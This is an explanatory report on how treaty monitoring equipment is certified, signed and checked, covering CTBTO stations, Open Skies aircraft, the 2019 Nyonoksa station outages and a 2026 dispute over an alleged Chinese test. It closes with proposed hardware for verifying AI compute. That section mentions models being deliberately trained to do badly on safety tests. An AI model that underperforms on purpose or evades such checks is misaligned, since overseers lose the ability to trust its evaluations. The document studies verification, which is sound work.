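Instrument noise ten decibels below the natural noise has a tenth of its power, so the ground's noise, rather than the instrument's, limits what the station can detect. A range of 120 decibels means the largest movement the station can record is a million times the smallest.

A host can meet these figures with any maker's equipment. In 2012, for example, the stations that detect radioactive xenon, a gas that can leak from an underground explosion, used French, Swedish and Russian systems. The French one measured gamma rays, while the other two counted gamma rays that arrived together with electrons. All three had to be able to detect one-thousandth of a becquerel of xenon-133 in a cubic metre of air, which is one decay every 1,000 seconds.

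This freedom means a host does not have to accept a rival's hardware, but it also means the PTS must understand many designs. The PTS is working with the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, specialist laboratories and manufacturers to develop type approval for critical equipment. Type approval would presumably reduce repeated testing of the same model, much as Open Skies experts certify one aircraft for a whole type.

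The standard is stricter about data format. Stations that transmit continuously must use an agreed format, currently CD-1.1, which specifies where the readings, times, status reports and signatures go. The international data centre in Vienna and the national data centres can then use the same software to read and check data from very different instruments.

### Certification at a station in Nevada

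The certification procedure takes much longer than the week that Open Skies allows for an aircraft. *Certification of U. S. International Monitoring System Stations*, by Herrington, Rembold and colleagues at Sandia, describes it from the host's side. Sandia prepares American stations for certification, and the team used the procedure successfully at PS47, a primary seismic station near Mina, Nevada.

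The operator first collects documents on almost everything at the site, including maps, sensor coordinates, land leases, wiring and block diagrams, descriptions of the locks and alarms, and specifications for the sensors, digitisers and communications. The PTS also asks about software, spare parts, repair procedures and the staff's experience. An Open Skies owner, by comparison, mostly has to describe the sensors.

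Sandia then tests the components. Engineers put a seismometer next to a calibrated one and compare how the two respond to the same ground motion. They also compare two of the station's own seismometers. Both should record the same motion, so any difference between their recordings comes mostly from instrument noise.

The digitiser, which turns the seismometer's voltage into numbers, needs separate tests. The engineers feed it a known voltage to check its accuracy, then replace the input with a resistor to measure the noise it produces by itself. They use a signal synchronised with GPS satellites to check whether it records the right time.

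The station then operates normally for a trial period, which lasts at least three months for some stations. Sandia looks for outages, gaps and spikes in the data and calculates how much of it arrives. For PS47, the US national data centre forwarded the data to Sandia, where software checked the readings, status reports and signatures. If the operator changes the equipment during the trial, certification may take longer.

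Before inviting the PTS, Sandia holds a mock certification visit. Its staff compare the wiring with the diagrams and the equipment with the inventory. They interrupt the power, restart the computers, cut the GPS signal and test the alarms. They also break the communication link to see whether the station stores its data and sends them later. Finally, they test signed commands and change a key remotely. The operator can then correct any faults before the official visit.

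The PTS team receives a certification manual, visits the station and asks for further tests. Afterwards it sends the host a formal list of issues, which may fall into four categories:

- actions required before certification
- strong recommendations
- additional information required
- corrections to the documents

The host responds in writing, and discussions continue until the team is satisfied. The team then makes a recommendation to the PTS's Certification Group, which decides.

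Other states help to set the requirements through the organisation's Working Group B, but the procedure gives them no vote on a particular station. A rival government therefore cannot delay a certification by refusing to sign the report, as the United States did with the Tu-214ON. But the states have to trust the PTS to apply the standard fairly. It may help that the PTS had 340 employees from 92 countries in July 2025.

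Few hosts can arrange a mock visit by a nuclear weapons laboratory. Certification also takes time even when a host is well prepared. Palmer Station's operator already ran 21 other stations in the network, but the station received its certification about seven months after it began sending data in March 2026.

### What happens when equipment changes

A station's certification shows that it met the standard at the time. CTBTO requires revalidation after any change that significantly affects the station's response to signals, its ability to detect them, or the quality or availability of its data. Replacing a worn-out seismometer would normally require this. The PTS has to confirm that the altered station still meets the requirements, but the host does not have to repeat the whole certification process.

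Because equipment ages, much of the work is renewing and revalidating facilities that are already certified. In 2025 the organisation had 62 replacement or renovation projects under way at certified facilities and completed 13 of them. That year the PTS revalidated ten stations and one xenon system, and certified only one new station.

Between these reviews, the PTS and the operators calibrate seismic and infrasound stations every year. Calibration tests a sensor's response to a known signal, much as an Open Skies crew tests its sensor by flying over bars of known width. It can reveal that a sensor has drifted or lost sensitivity, though an operator who knew the test date could fix a fault beforehand.

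Certified stations often fall short of the required 98% availability. According to CTBTO's background document, average availability in 2024 was 87.8% for primary seismic stations, 84.1% for auxiliary seismic stations, 84.5% for hydroacoustic stations and 97.5% for infrasound stations. The PTS evidently does not withdraw certification whenever a station misses the target. That is sensible when a storm has cut a cable, but it means that certification is weak evidence that a station is working today.

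### From the ground to Vienna

Ten seconds of data from a seismic station that measures movement in three directions would pass through these steps:

1. The seismometer turns the movement in each direction into a voltage.
2. The digitiser measures each voltage 40 times a second and adds the time from a GPS receiver. This gives 400 readings for each direction, or channel.
3. A signing device computes a hash of each channel's data and signs it with the private key.
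4. The station's equipment combines the three signed channels into one frame, adds a sequence number and signs the whole frame. The station or the national data centre keeps a copy for at least a week.
5. The frame travels to Vienna by satellite or land line, sometimes through the host's national data centre.
6. The data centre in Vienna checks the signatures with the station's public key and makes the data available to the signatory states, which can check them again.

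With four signatures in each ten-second frame, the station would produce 34,560 signatures a day.

Because each channel is signed separately, it can be taken out of its frame without losing the proof of origin. When the primary network detects an event, the data centre in Vienna asks suitable auxiliary stations for the relevant minutes of data. The stations can reply by e-mail with the signed channels converted into text, and the recipient can still check every signature.

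When the link to Vienna comes back after a failure, the station sends its newest data first and gradually fills in the older data. Gaps in the sequence numbers show which frames are still missing.

### Alarms inside the signed data

The PTS wants stations to sign their data as close to the sensor as possible. Kromer, Harris and Townsend summarise its rules in *Seismic Data Acquisition System (SDAS) Component Evaluation*. Digitising and signing must take place at the sensor site, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. A separate hardware device must compute the signature, create the keys internally and never reveal the private key.

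Devices for deep boreholes or the sea floor have to be small and durable, so engineers have not always been able to put the signing equipment right beside the sensor. Manufacturers have since built digitisers with room for a signing card. *Evaluation of the Geotech Smart24 data acquisition system* (Hart, 2008) reports tests of one such digitiser with its card switched on. This design leaves no exposed cable between the digitiser and the signing card, but the cable from the seismometer to the digitiser still carries an unsigned voltage.

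Switches on the doors and lids of vaults, cabinets and boreholes detect when someone opens them. Stations that send continuous data report an opening as a status flag in the signed data. If an operator deleted the flag, the signature check in Vienna would fail. Radionuclide stations, which transmit less often, send a message when a switch changes state.

An alarm shows that someone opened the door but not what they did inside. Ordinary maintenance also sets it off, so staff in Vienna compare alarms with the published maintenance plans. A host could interfere with a sensor during a scheduled repair, when an alarm would be expected.

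### Who may give a station orders

The PTS can also send commands to a station, for example to start a calibration or change its keys. A forged calibration command could cause a seismometer to miss a tremor while it responds to the test signal. The sender therefore signs each command, and the station checks the signature before acting. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) extends the rule to every remote session, including those in which technicians repair software.

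Signed commands also protect the host, because it can see what the PTS asked its station to do and a third state cannot easily impersonate the PTS. But the station needs a current list of the people authorized to issue commands. If the list is out of date, the station may execute a command from someone who has lost that authority.

### Keys and certificates

A signature is only useful if the recipient knows which public key belongs to which station. Otherwise a host could generate its own pair of keys, sign false data with one and pass the other off as the station's. The test-ban network prevents this with certificates, which are signed statements that a particular public key belongs to a particular station. The PTS runs the network's certificate authority, the body that issues them.

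Crawford and Chadwick's *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system* gives the fullest account of how such a system came about. They do not name the organisation they studied, but its sensors in the earth and oceans, national data centres and signature standard all match those of the test-ban network.

In their account, a team of observers goes to the station and watches the device create its keys. The private key stays inside the device, and the observers send the public key to the key-management centre in messages they sign themselves. Several operators there check the signatures and confirm that the observers were at the site. The authority issues the certificate only if a minimum number of operators agree, for instance three out of five, so no single employee can register a false key.

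The designers had considered splitting the certificate authority's signing key among several parties, so that a minimum number of them would have to cooperate to sign. But there was no practical way to do this with the US government's Digital Signature Standard, which several countries preferred because its keys could only make and check signatures. Those countries did not want to spread a technology such as RSA, which could also encrypt. The organisation therefore settled for requiring several people to approve each certificate.

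This is weaker than Simmons's chain of boxes, in which rival states hold separate keys. A test-ban station relies on one signing device for each set of readings, and trust is shared through office procedures that people have to follow. But this is much easier to run at hundreds of sites, and the host does not have to accept a box from every state that wants to check the data.

The certificates are kept in a directory, along with lists of those no longer valid. The data centre in Vienna and the national data centres can consult it, so any signatory state can check a station's data for itself. According to Sandia, the Vienna centre does not use data with a failed signature to detect events. This keeps forged readings out of the analysis, but an expired certificate or a software fault could exclude genuine ones.

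To replace a station's key, an authorised person sends the station a signed command, and the device creates a new pair of keys. The device signs its request for a new certificate with the old private key, to authenticate the new one, and continues to use the old key until the certificate arrives. Some devices cannot store two pairs, so they have to start using the new key at once, and recipients cannot authenticate their data until the authority has issued the certificate. If someone changes a key without permission, no certificate will match the new signatures, and staff have to visit the station to restore trust.

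Crawford and Chadwick found that users who understood this system thought it worked but disliked the extra labour and computing. Others considered the burden excessive. Checking so many signatures also put a noticeable load on the data centre's computers.

### Sandia's trials

Engineers needed several years to turn the idea into working equipment. Sandia's *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996) called for signatures on both data and commands, protection of the sensors against tampering, and shared control of the keys. It also noted that the states had not agreed on which threats the system should withstand. Without that agreement, it is hard to say how strong a lock or a signing device needs to be.

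Two demonstrations followed. *Data surety demonstrations* (1998) covers a trial of the key-management system and hardware that signed data and commands, first as an addition to existing equipment and then as part of a new system. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999) covers an American air sampler that e-mailed its results. Engineers fitted it with a plug-in signing card and used an existing standard for signed e-mail. They sent signed results to a data centre, exchanged signed commands with the sampler and changed its keys remotely.

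Correct authentication was harder at real stations. Herrington and colleagues wrote that it had been "problematic", partly because operators and manufacturers lacked detailed specifications from the PTS. By then suitable equipment was on sale, and Sandia had evaluated the devices for PS47.

In May and June 2002, Kromer and colleagues tested another system that the US Air Force proposed for some of its stations. The results were uneven:

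| Function | Result |
|---|---|
| Signing data | Worked; the station's public key verified the signatures |
| Alarm on the signing unit's own cover | Worked |
| Alarm on the vault or borehole | Not tested, because hardware was missing |
| Changing keys | Worked with test software after engineers found a bug, which the supplier reported fixed; not yet tested with the operator's software |
| Authenticating remote commands | Not tested, because software and documents were missing |

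The unit's signing card met level 2 of FIPS 140-1, a US government security standard, but the testers had not yet confirmed that the unit used the card securely. A device with a certified component can still be insecure, for example if its software lets an intruder submit false readings for signature. Level 2 also required only that physical tampering leave evidence, such as a broken seal. It did not require the card to erase its keys when someone opened it, a protection that Sandia's borehole device had in the 1970s.

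### New signatures and common software

A station may have to stay in service through several generations of cryptography, as older methods become less secure. In 1999, the PTS adopted the Digital Signature Standard with 1,024-bit keys and the SHA-1 hash function. Miljanovic, Marty and colleagues explain in *Improvements to the Standard Station Interface (SSI) software* that researchers later found weaknesses in SHA-1 and that the keys had become too short to provide a comfortable security margin.

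The known attacks on SHA-1 let someone construct two files with the same hash. They do not provide a practical way to match the hash of a reading a station has already signed, so they did not make old seismic records easy to forge. But a treaty body would find it awkward to defend evidence that relied on a broken standard.

The PTS therefore planned a gradual move to elliptic-curve signatures, which provide the same security with much shorter keys. A 256-bit elliptic-curve key is roughly as hard to break as a 3,072-bit key of the older kind. Sandia's 2014 presentation listed the new method. Stations running the PTS's own software adopted it later, with successful tests in Brazil, Paraguay and Ukraine in 2018. These signatures still depend on a random number that the device generates, so a subliminal channel remains possible.

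The signing devices also needed replacing after the maker of the preferred model announced in 2017 that it would stop production. The PTS added support for a smart card that cost 56 euros, where the old device had cost more than 1,000, and tested it at a German station. Because the standard did not prescribe one product, the PTS could make the change without renegotiating anything.

The software that performs these tasks has become more uniform. The PTS owns a program called the Standard Station Interface, which collects, signs, stores and transmits data. By 2019 it was running at more than 100 of the network's sites, including seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations. A common program is easier to support, and a host can study one program instead of a different one from each manufacturer. But a serious flaw in it could affect a large part of the network at once, including stations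 meant to serve as checks on one another.

Miljanovic and colleagues wrote that handling keys and certificates still had known technical shortcomings and often caused problems when staff set up a station. In 2025 the PTS was installing the latest version of the software only on newly deployed computers, so older versions will stay in use for some time.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature does not stop a host from interfering with what the sensor measures. If the host ran heavy machinery near a seismometer, the vibration could hide a faint tremor even though the instrument worked perfectly and every signature was valid. Analysts in Vienna watch for sudden changes in a station's background noise, but a host could increase the noise slowly or blame it on building work.

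An operator could cheat even more easily at a manual radionuclide station. Radionuclide stations draw at least 12,000 cubic metres of air through a filter each day, and at manual stations a person moves the filter to the detector. If the operator substituted a clean filter, the detector would produce a genuine measurement of the wrong filter. One of the network's laboratories could measure that filter again, but it would find nothing either.

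An intruder who reaches the equipment that feeds the signing device can alter the data before the device signs them, for example by attaching a signal generator to the seismometer cable. The door switch should report the intrusion, but if the intruder bypasses it or enters during maintenance, the device will put a valid signature on the false readings.

A thief who copied the private key could sign false data from anywhere, but would also have to stop the genuine data from arriving and continue the sequence of frames convincingly. Once the PTS discovered the theft, it could revoke the certificate. It would then have to work out when the theft happened, because every record signed since then would be suspect.

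Finally, a host can stop transmitting, as several Russian stations did in August 2019. Stations break down often enough that a host can plausibly blame a fault for a gap of a few hours.

### How other stations expose a false record

Overlap between stations is the best protection against these tricks. Sandia treats authentication as having two parts, the security of the data and comparison with the rest of the network.

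This check is precise because seismic waves travel at known speeds. Suppose stations in other countries have located and timed an explosion 800 kilometres from a station run by the suspected state. The fastest waves travel at about 8 kilometres a second through the rock just below the Earth's crust, so they should reach the station about 100 seconds after the explosion. If the record shows nothing, the host has to explain why. If someone has changed the recorded arrival time by ten seconds, the distance calculated from it will be wrong by about 80 kilometres and will not fit the other stations' data.

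Faking an explosion to accuse another state would be harder still. The forger would need signals with matching strength and timing from stations that other governments operate. To make the explosion look nuclear, the forger might also need the wind to carry radioactive particles or gases, in the right proportions, to the right places.

After a detection, the data centre in Vienna requests data from all auxiliary stations within 30 degrees (about 3,300 kilometres) of the estimated location, an area that often includes several countries. One kind of sensor can also make up for gaps in another. Coxhead and Jepsen note that hydroacoustic coverage is limited in the Arctic and the Mediterranean, but that seismic stations can detect underwater explosions when the waves pass into land. States can also use records from the many seismic stations outside the treaty network, though those stations do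 not have to follow its rules for signing data.

Overlap is least helpful with very small explosions. The negotiators compared network designs using a one-kiloton explosion (1,000 tonnes of TNT) as the reference. A much smaller explosion, or a muffled one, may produce a clear signal only at the nearest stations. In a large country, those stations could all belong to the state that tested, and other governments would have to rely on the alarms and signatures of equipment in that state's possession.

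## Refused approvals, silent stations and withdrawals

States completed 1,580 Open Skies flights between 2002 and the end of 2021, according to Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement on the withdrawal of the Russian Federation* (2021). Russia flew 646 of them and received 449. The flights continued during the fighting in eastern Ukraine in 2014, but political disputes interrupted the treaty's work more than once. From January 2011 to July 2012, an argument between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus's application to join paralysed the OSCC. No flights took place in 2018 because Georgia refused to accept Russian flights and the parties could not agree on the year's quotas.

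Most of the serious complaints were about access:

| Complaint | Who raised it | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Russia bars flights near South Ossetia and Abkhazia (from 2010) | United States and others | Access |
| Georgia refuses Russian flights (from 2012) | Russia | Access |
| Russia limits flights over Kaliningrad (from 2014) | United States and allies | Access |
| Russia's digital cameras might collect too much (2015–2016) | Some US officials | Equipment |
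| The Tu-214ON needs further study (2018) | United States, which named no fault | Equipment |
| Russia refuses a flight over a military exercise (2019) | United States and Canada | Access |
| NATO states might pass images to the United States (2020) | Russia | Use of the data |

The certification procedure settled both equipment complaints, though the United States signed the Tu-214ON report late. The access disputes lasted much longer.

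### Where Russia would not let aircraft fly

The treaty forbids flights within 10 kilometres of the border of a state that is not a party. In May 2010 Russia began applying this rule along its border with South Ossetia and Abkhazia, two regions that broke away from Georgia, because it recognises them as independent states. Every other party considers them part of Georgia, which has joined the treaty, according to the U.S. State Department's *2020 Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2020). Georgia responded in 2012 by ceasing to apply the treaty to Russia. In April 2018 Russia offered to lift its ban if Georgia accepted Russian flights again, but a year later it rejected an American, Swedish and German plan to fly in the restricted area.

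In 2014 Russia announced that flights from Kubinka airfield near Moscow could cover no more than 500 kilometres over Kaliningrad, the Russian region between Poland and Lithuania. These flights may cover up to 5,500 kilometres in total, enough to see the whole region. The United States replied that the treaty does not allow a separate limit within the total, and that an OSCC decision forbids a state to reduce an airfield's maximum distance. In 2017 Russia rejected three American flight plans because of the limit, and the teams shortened their routes under protest. Other states tried again in 2019 with the same result.

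The third dispute concerned a single flight over TSENTR 2019, a large military exercise. On 17 September, Russia signed an American and Canadian flight plan that included the exercise area near Orenburg. Two days later it refused that part of the flight as unsafe and produced a notice restricting the airspace within 150 kilometres of Orenburg airfield. The notice allowed aircraft to fly above 27,000 feet (about 8,200 metres), so the team offered to fly at 37,000 feet. Russia still refused and proposed a flight after the exercise in the area had finished. If the U.S. State Department describes the notice correctly, the safety argument was weak, because the notice would have allowed an airliner to fly the same route.

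In all three cases Russia restricted the flights openly, so the monitoring parties knew which ground they had not seen and could draw their own conclusions. A camera secretly rigged to blur its pictures over Orenburg would have served Russia better, but only if the other parties did not detect the tampering.

Both governments also made the flights less convenient. In 2017 the United States limited flights over part of Hawaii to 900 kilometres, stopped waiving certain air safety rules and withdrew overnight accommodation at some refuelling airfields. It called these measures reversible and consistent with the treaty. Russia responded with similar measures.

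Russia relaxed its position somewhat in early 2020. It allowed a joint American, Estonian and Latvian flight over Kaliningrad (Kimball 2020, *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*). In March the US representative to the OSCE said Russia would no longer object to flights over one of its major exercises.

### Why the two largest parties left

President Trump announced in May 2020 that the United States would withdraw from the Open Skies Treaty. His administration cited Russia's restrictions as its main reason, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which also mentions refused flights over Chechnya and altitude limits over Moscow. The State Department's published findings for 2019 include no charge that Russia had flown an unapproved sensor or altered an approved one.

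Russia's main complaint was that, after the United States left the treaty, Russia could no longer fly over American territory, but America's allies could still photograph Russia and might pass the pictures to Washington. According to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov asked the other parties in November 2020 for written promises that they would not share the data and would allow flights over American bases on their territory.

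Russia submitted a draft decision to the OSCC on 11 December 2020. The commission was due to discuss it in January, but on 22 December Russia demanded that the other parties accept it before the new year. Sixteen European states rejected the ultimatum but remained willing to discuss the proposal in the commission. On 15 January 2021, Russia announced that it was starting the procedure to leave the treaty.

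Russia had reason to worry that another government would give copies of the images to an ally. Inspectors can establish that a picture is genuine and no sharper than the treaty allows, but they cannot prevent that kind of sharing. Only a promise could address the risk, and by then neither side had much faith in the other's promises.

Joe Biden had criticised the withdrawal as a candidate, but his administration told Russia on 27 May 2021 that the United States would not return. A State Department memo had argued that rejoining while Russia continued to violate the treaty would send the wrong message. Rejoining would also have required a two-thirds Senate vote or a legally doubtful way to avoid one. The Russian Foreign Ministry blamed the treaty's decline entirely on the United States, and especially on "hawks" in Washington. That account omits Russia's own restrictions, which had given the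 treaty's American opponents their best argument.

### The aircraft and the remaining parties

The US Air Force retired its two OC-135B observation aircraft and planned to fly them to storage in Arizona in May and June 2021. Russia could no longer fly treaty missions itself, but it offered to provide Belarus with aircraft and sensors if Belarus remained a party.

At the end of 2021, eight of the remaining 32 parties had certified aircraft, but this number overstates what was available. Bulgaria had stopped flying, Canada and France shared one sensor pod, and Sweden had decided to stop leasing its aircraft to others. Germany and Romania were still certifying new aircraft. Germany had already used its new Airbus A319 to photograph flood damage at home in July 2021, outside the treaty.

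The parties also had fewer useful places to fly. NATO members do not fly over each other, and almost a third of all past flights had been over Russia and Belarus. Canada had made more than half its flights there. Graef expected Western interest to shift towards Belarus and Ukraine, and possibly Georgia and Bosnia and Herzegovina. But at the end of 2021 the parties had not agreed on quotas for 2022, and Belarus planned neither to make nor to receive flights that year. Russia's invasion in February 2022 then closed Ukraine's airspace.

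Russia had said Belarus would leave with it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty*. Belarus stayed, though it still had trouble finding an aircraft in 2025. The remaining parties have kept the rules and the commission, but the United States and Russia, whose mutual suspicion had made the rules necessary, have both left.

### Nyonoksa, August 2019

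The test-ban network has performed best when the state under suspicion did not run the stations. In February 2013, the network was the only system in the world to detect radioactivity from North Korea's nuclear test, according to CTBTO's *Chinese monitoring stations now sending data*. It also easily located the magnitude 6.1 tremor from North Korea's September 2017 test, according to Defense One's *North Korea Is Testing Not Just Bombs, But the Entire Global Nuclear Monitoring System*. An accident in Russia showed the risk of having the host run the most important stations.

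On the morning of 8 August 2019, something exploded at Nyonoksa, a weapons test site on the White Sea. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, reported that five employees had died in an accident involving "isotopic power sources". Analysts at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies concluded that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile (Webb, 2019, *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*). In Severodvinsk, 25 kilometres to the east, the radiation level briefly rose from about 0.11 to 2 microsieverts an hour (University of Vienna, *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)*).

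The CTBTO announced on 10 August that four of the network's stations, one seismic and three infrasound, had detected an event coinciding with the explosion, The Barents Observer reported. The same day, the two Russian radionuclide stations nearest the site stopped sending data. By 13 August, only two of Russia's seven radionuclide stations were still transmitting.

Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, published a simulation of how the wind might have carried any radioactive material. Reports by The Fiji Times and DW identify the five silent stations, which can be set beside the simulation:

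| Station | Stopped sending | Simulated arrival of the plume | Status on 20 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August | 10 August | Silent |
| Kirov | 10 August | 11 August | Silent |
| Zalesovo | 13 August | 13 August | Silent |
| Bilibino | 13 August | Outside the map | Sending again |
| Peleduy | By 13 August | Not reported | Sending again |

Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". On 20 August the Kremlin said there was nothing to worry about, according to Reuters' *Kremlin says no cause for alarm after nuclear sensors go offline* (2019). But Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said the same day that sending data was "strictly voluntary" and that the CTBTO's mandate did not cover weapons development. He had a legal case, because the treaty was not in force and the accident was not a nuclear test, but Russia would not have needed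 one if the stations had only had a network fault.

Pollack (2019), in *Guest Post*, reports that Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a physicist at the Middlebury Institute, calculated that five independent failures within days of each other were extraordinarily unlikely. For illustration, if each of seven stations were independently out of service a tenth of the time, the chance of finding at least five down on a given day would be about 1 in 5,700.

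The important assumption is that the failures were independent. One fault in a shared link could silence several stations together, roughly as the Russian explanation implied. But the stations did not all stop at once, and the three that stayed silent longest were on the plume's simulated path. Russia probably interrupted the data on purpose, though no published evidence proves it.

Peleduy and Bilibino sent stored data when they came back online, so at least part of their record survived. If someone had also turned off the air samplers, the stations would have had no stored data to send.

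Stations in other countries had picked up the explosion's sound and tremor, which crossed borders within minutes or hours, but they could not fill the gap in radioactivity data. In the simulation, the plume stayed almost entirely over Russia and took ten days to reach the first foreign station, at Ulaanbaatar in Mongolia. By then the shortest-lived isotopes would have decayed.

The best public clue came from Russia's own weather service, which reported strontium-91, barium-139, barium-140 and lanthanum-140 in Severodvinsk. These isotopes showed that the accident had involved nuclear fission. They support the theory of a small reactor, but Pollack observes that little else about the design can be inferred from them. The missing measurements might have revealed more, which would have been a good reason to withhold them.

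Ryabkov called Russia's transmissions voluntary before Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban in 2023, so the withdrawal did not create this problem. Russia remained a signatory with access to the network's data, but the withdrawal further delayed the point at which transmissions become compulsory.

### China's stations

Until 2013, none of China's stations was connected to the data centre in Vienna, although China had built most of them. By 1 January 2014, the centre was receiving data from several. The radionuclide station at Lanzhou became China's first certified station in December 2016 (CTBTO, *First station certified in China*, 2016). Four more were certified between September and December 2017 (CTBTO, 2017).

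All five Chinese stations stopped transmitting in 2018 and did not resume until August 2019. The United States accused China of frequently blocking data and listed this among its reasons for suspecting secret nuclear tests. But a CTBTO spokeswoman quoted by Kimball said transmission had stopped once the stations completed testing and certification, and resumed when the CTBTO and the Chinese operators finished negotiating contracts for running them.

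This explanation is plausible, and even the State Department wrote that there were "more plausible explanations" than a hidden test. Kimball treats the interruption as a normal part of certification, which seems too generous because the stations had already been certified. Whatever the cause, the other states had no data from the five stations for more than a year.

China has since moved closer to completing its part of the network. In October 2025, the head of the CTBTO presented the certificate for the Kunming infrasound station and helped launch the certification of two auxiliary seismic stations, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry. CTBTO's *Country Profiles* lists six certified stations and four that are installed but not yet certified. China still has no facility agreement with the organisation.

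### A faint signal near Lop Nur

On 30 October 2025, Trump said that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026), this was the first direct American accusation that China had broken its obligations as a signatory. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for American testing.

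Both sides found support in monitoring data. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, responded on 6 February that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion on the date of the alleged test. Five days later, China's ambassador in Vienna cited this statement to reject the accusation (Chinese Foreign Ministry, 2026).

On 17 February another US official, Christopher Yeaw, gave details of the alleged test, including a time of 9:18 GMT and a magnitude of about 2.75. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that the American case relied on a tremor recorded in Kazakhstan. Floyd then confirmed that the network had detected two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart. According to the same statement (CTBTO, 2026), the network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far smaller,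 so the data could not establish their cause with confidence.

Floyd's second statement was consistent with his first but made it much less useful to China. Finding no signal that looks like a nuclear test is good evidence against a large explosion but poor evidence against a small one.

The location was also uncertain. The coordinates that Floyd gave put the two events about 60 kilometres apart, and both were well over 100 kilometres from China's Lop Nur test site, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), an analysis from a Japanese research institute. If the coordinates are accurate, they weaken the accusation. But NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute that found one small signal from the region, warned that nobody could determine the signal's exact origin.

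NORSAR also examined the shape of the signal. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and mainly produces compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock. An earthquake usually produces stronger shear waves, which move the rock from side to side. The signal's compressional waves were strong, as an explosion's would be, but some earthquakes look similar, especially when only one station has a good record. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

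DiNanno said that China had hidden its tests by decoupling, which means muffling the explosion in a large underground cavity. A 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which Liang summarises, found that decoupling in hard rock could make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 300-ton test would then look like one of about 7.5 to 15 tons. Analysts can sometimes detect explosions that small at a known test site by comparing new signals with records of old tests, but this works best when the new explosion is close to the old ones.

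The published arguments in this case were about what the signals meant, not whether someone had forged them. A valid signature could not help tell an earthquake from an explosion. An on-site inspection might have helped, but the treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force.

Even a clearer signal might not have settled every accusation, because the treaty bans all nuclear explosions but does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States counts any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, including "hydronuclear" tests, which release very little energy. VCDNP (2026), a disarmament centre in Vienna, agrees that hydronuclear tests would violate the ban. In 2020 the State Department accused Russia of experiments that violated this standard, but admitted that it did not know how many, if any, Russia had conducted in 2019. Such experiments can be too small for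 the network to detect.

### Secret alterations

None of these disputes led to a public finding that a state had secretly altered a certified camera, seismometer or signing device. The closest cases were suspicions, such as General Rand's about raw image data. Some observers also suspected that Russia had tampered with its stations after Nyonoksa. If it did, the known effect was that the stations stopped sending data, which the CTBTO noticed at once.

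The absence of a public case is only limited evidence that nobody cheated, and its strength depends on how likely the checks were to expose cheating. Inspectors were well equipped to find hidden cameras, so a clean record over 1,580 flights is fair evidence that there were none, but it is weak evidence that nobody altered the software.

A government that discovered an alteration might keep quiet to protect its source or avoid a crisis. The U.S. State Department says that some of its findings of violations appear only in the classified versions of its compliance report, so outsiders cannot treat the published list as complete.

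States also had easier options than tampering with certified equipment. Russia could refuse a flight over an exercise or call its data transmissions voluntary, and it faced limited consequences for either. Secretly rebuilding a certified sensor would have taken more work and caused a worse scandal if discovered. The lack of publicly known tampering may be due as much to these easier options as to the strength of the inspections.

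## Proposed AI verification hardware and why chips are harder to inspect than cameras

The equipment used under both treaties recorded information that hosts could safely share, but much of the data an AI chip processes is secret. The same chip can also be used to train a model one day and to answer customers' questions the next. Designers of an AI verification module therefore have to choose a few facts for it to report and prevent it from revealing anything else.

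Location is the simplest property to verify. A computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its private key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is therefore at most 600 kilometres away. The host can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look nearer. However, if someone has copied the private key, a computer close to the sender could answer in the chip's place.

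An agreement might also limit the computing that goes into one AI model. If 10,000 chips each perform 400 trillion operations a second for 100 days, the total is 10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (8.64 × 10⁶), or about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The modules have to count operations and also establish which chips worked on the same model, because otherwise a host could report one large training run as several small ones.

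Checking whether the host ran the work it declared takes more equipment. The host keeps a record of each job, and the monitoring party picks some jobs at random for another computer to repeat. If a share p of the records is false and the computer repeats n jobs, the chance of missing every false record is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 300, that chance is about 5%, so 300 matching results give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the records are false.

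In a data centre with 100,000 chips, 1% of the work could still use 1,000 of them. The method also suits short jobs better than training, which can occupy a whole data centre for weeks.

### A module inside the chip's enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the module into the same tamper-proof enclosure as the chip. Each enclosure would hold one or more AI chips, their memory and a "guarantee processor" that sits between the chip and the outside world. It would have access to all data and instructions going in and out, and to part of the chip's internal state.

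A guarantee processor would send out signed statements, for example that a model took less than a certain amount of computing to train. Guarantee processors on different chips could combine their counts, so one statement could cover thousands of chips without revealing the exact total. They might also report a model's score on a safety test without revealing the model. But Petrie and colleagues regard it as a very difficult open problem to stop someone from deliberately training a model to do badly on such a test.

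If anyone tried to open the enclosure, both chips would erase their secrets, including the signing key, much as Sandia's borehole package did. An optional version would also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

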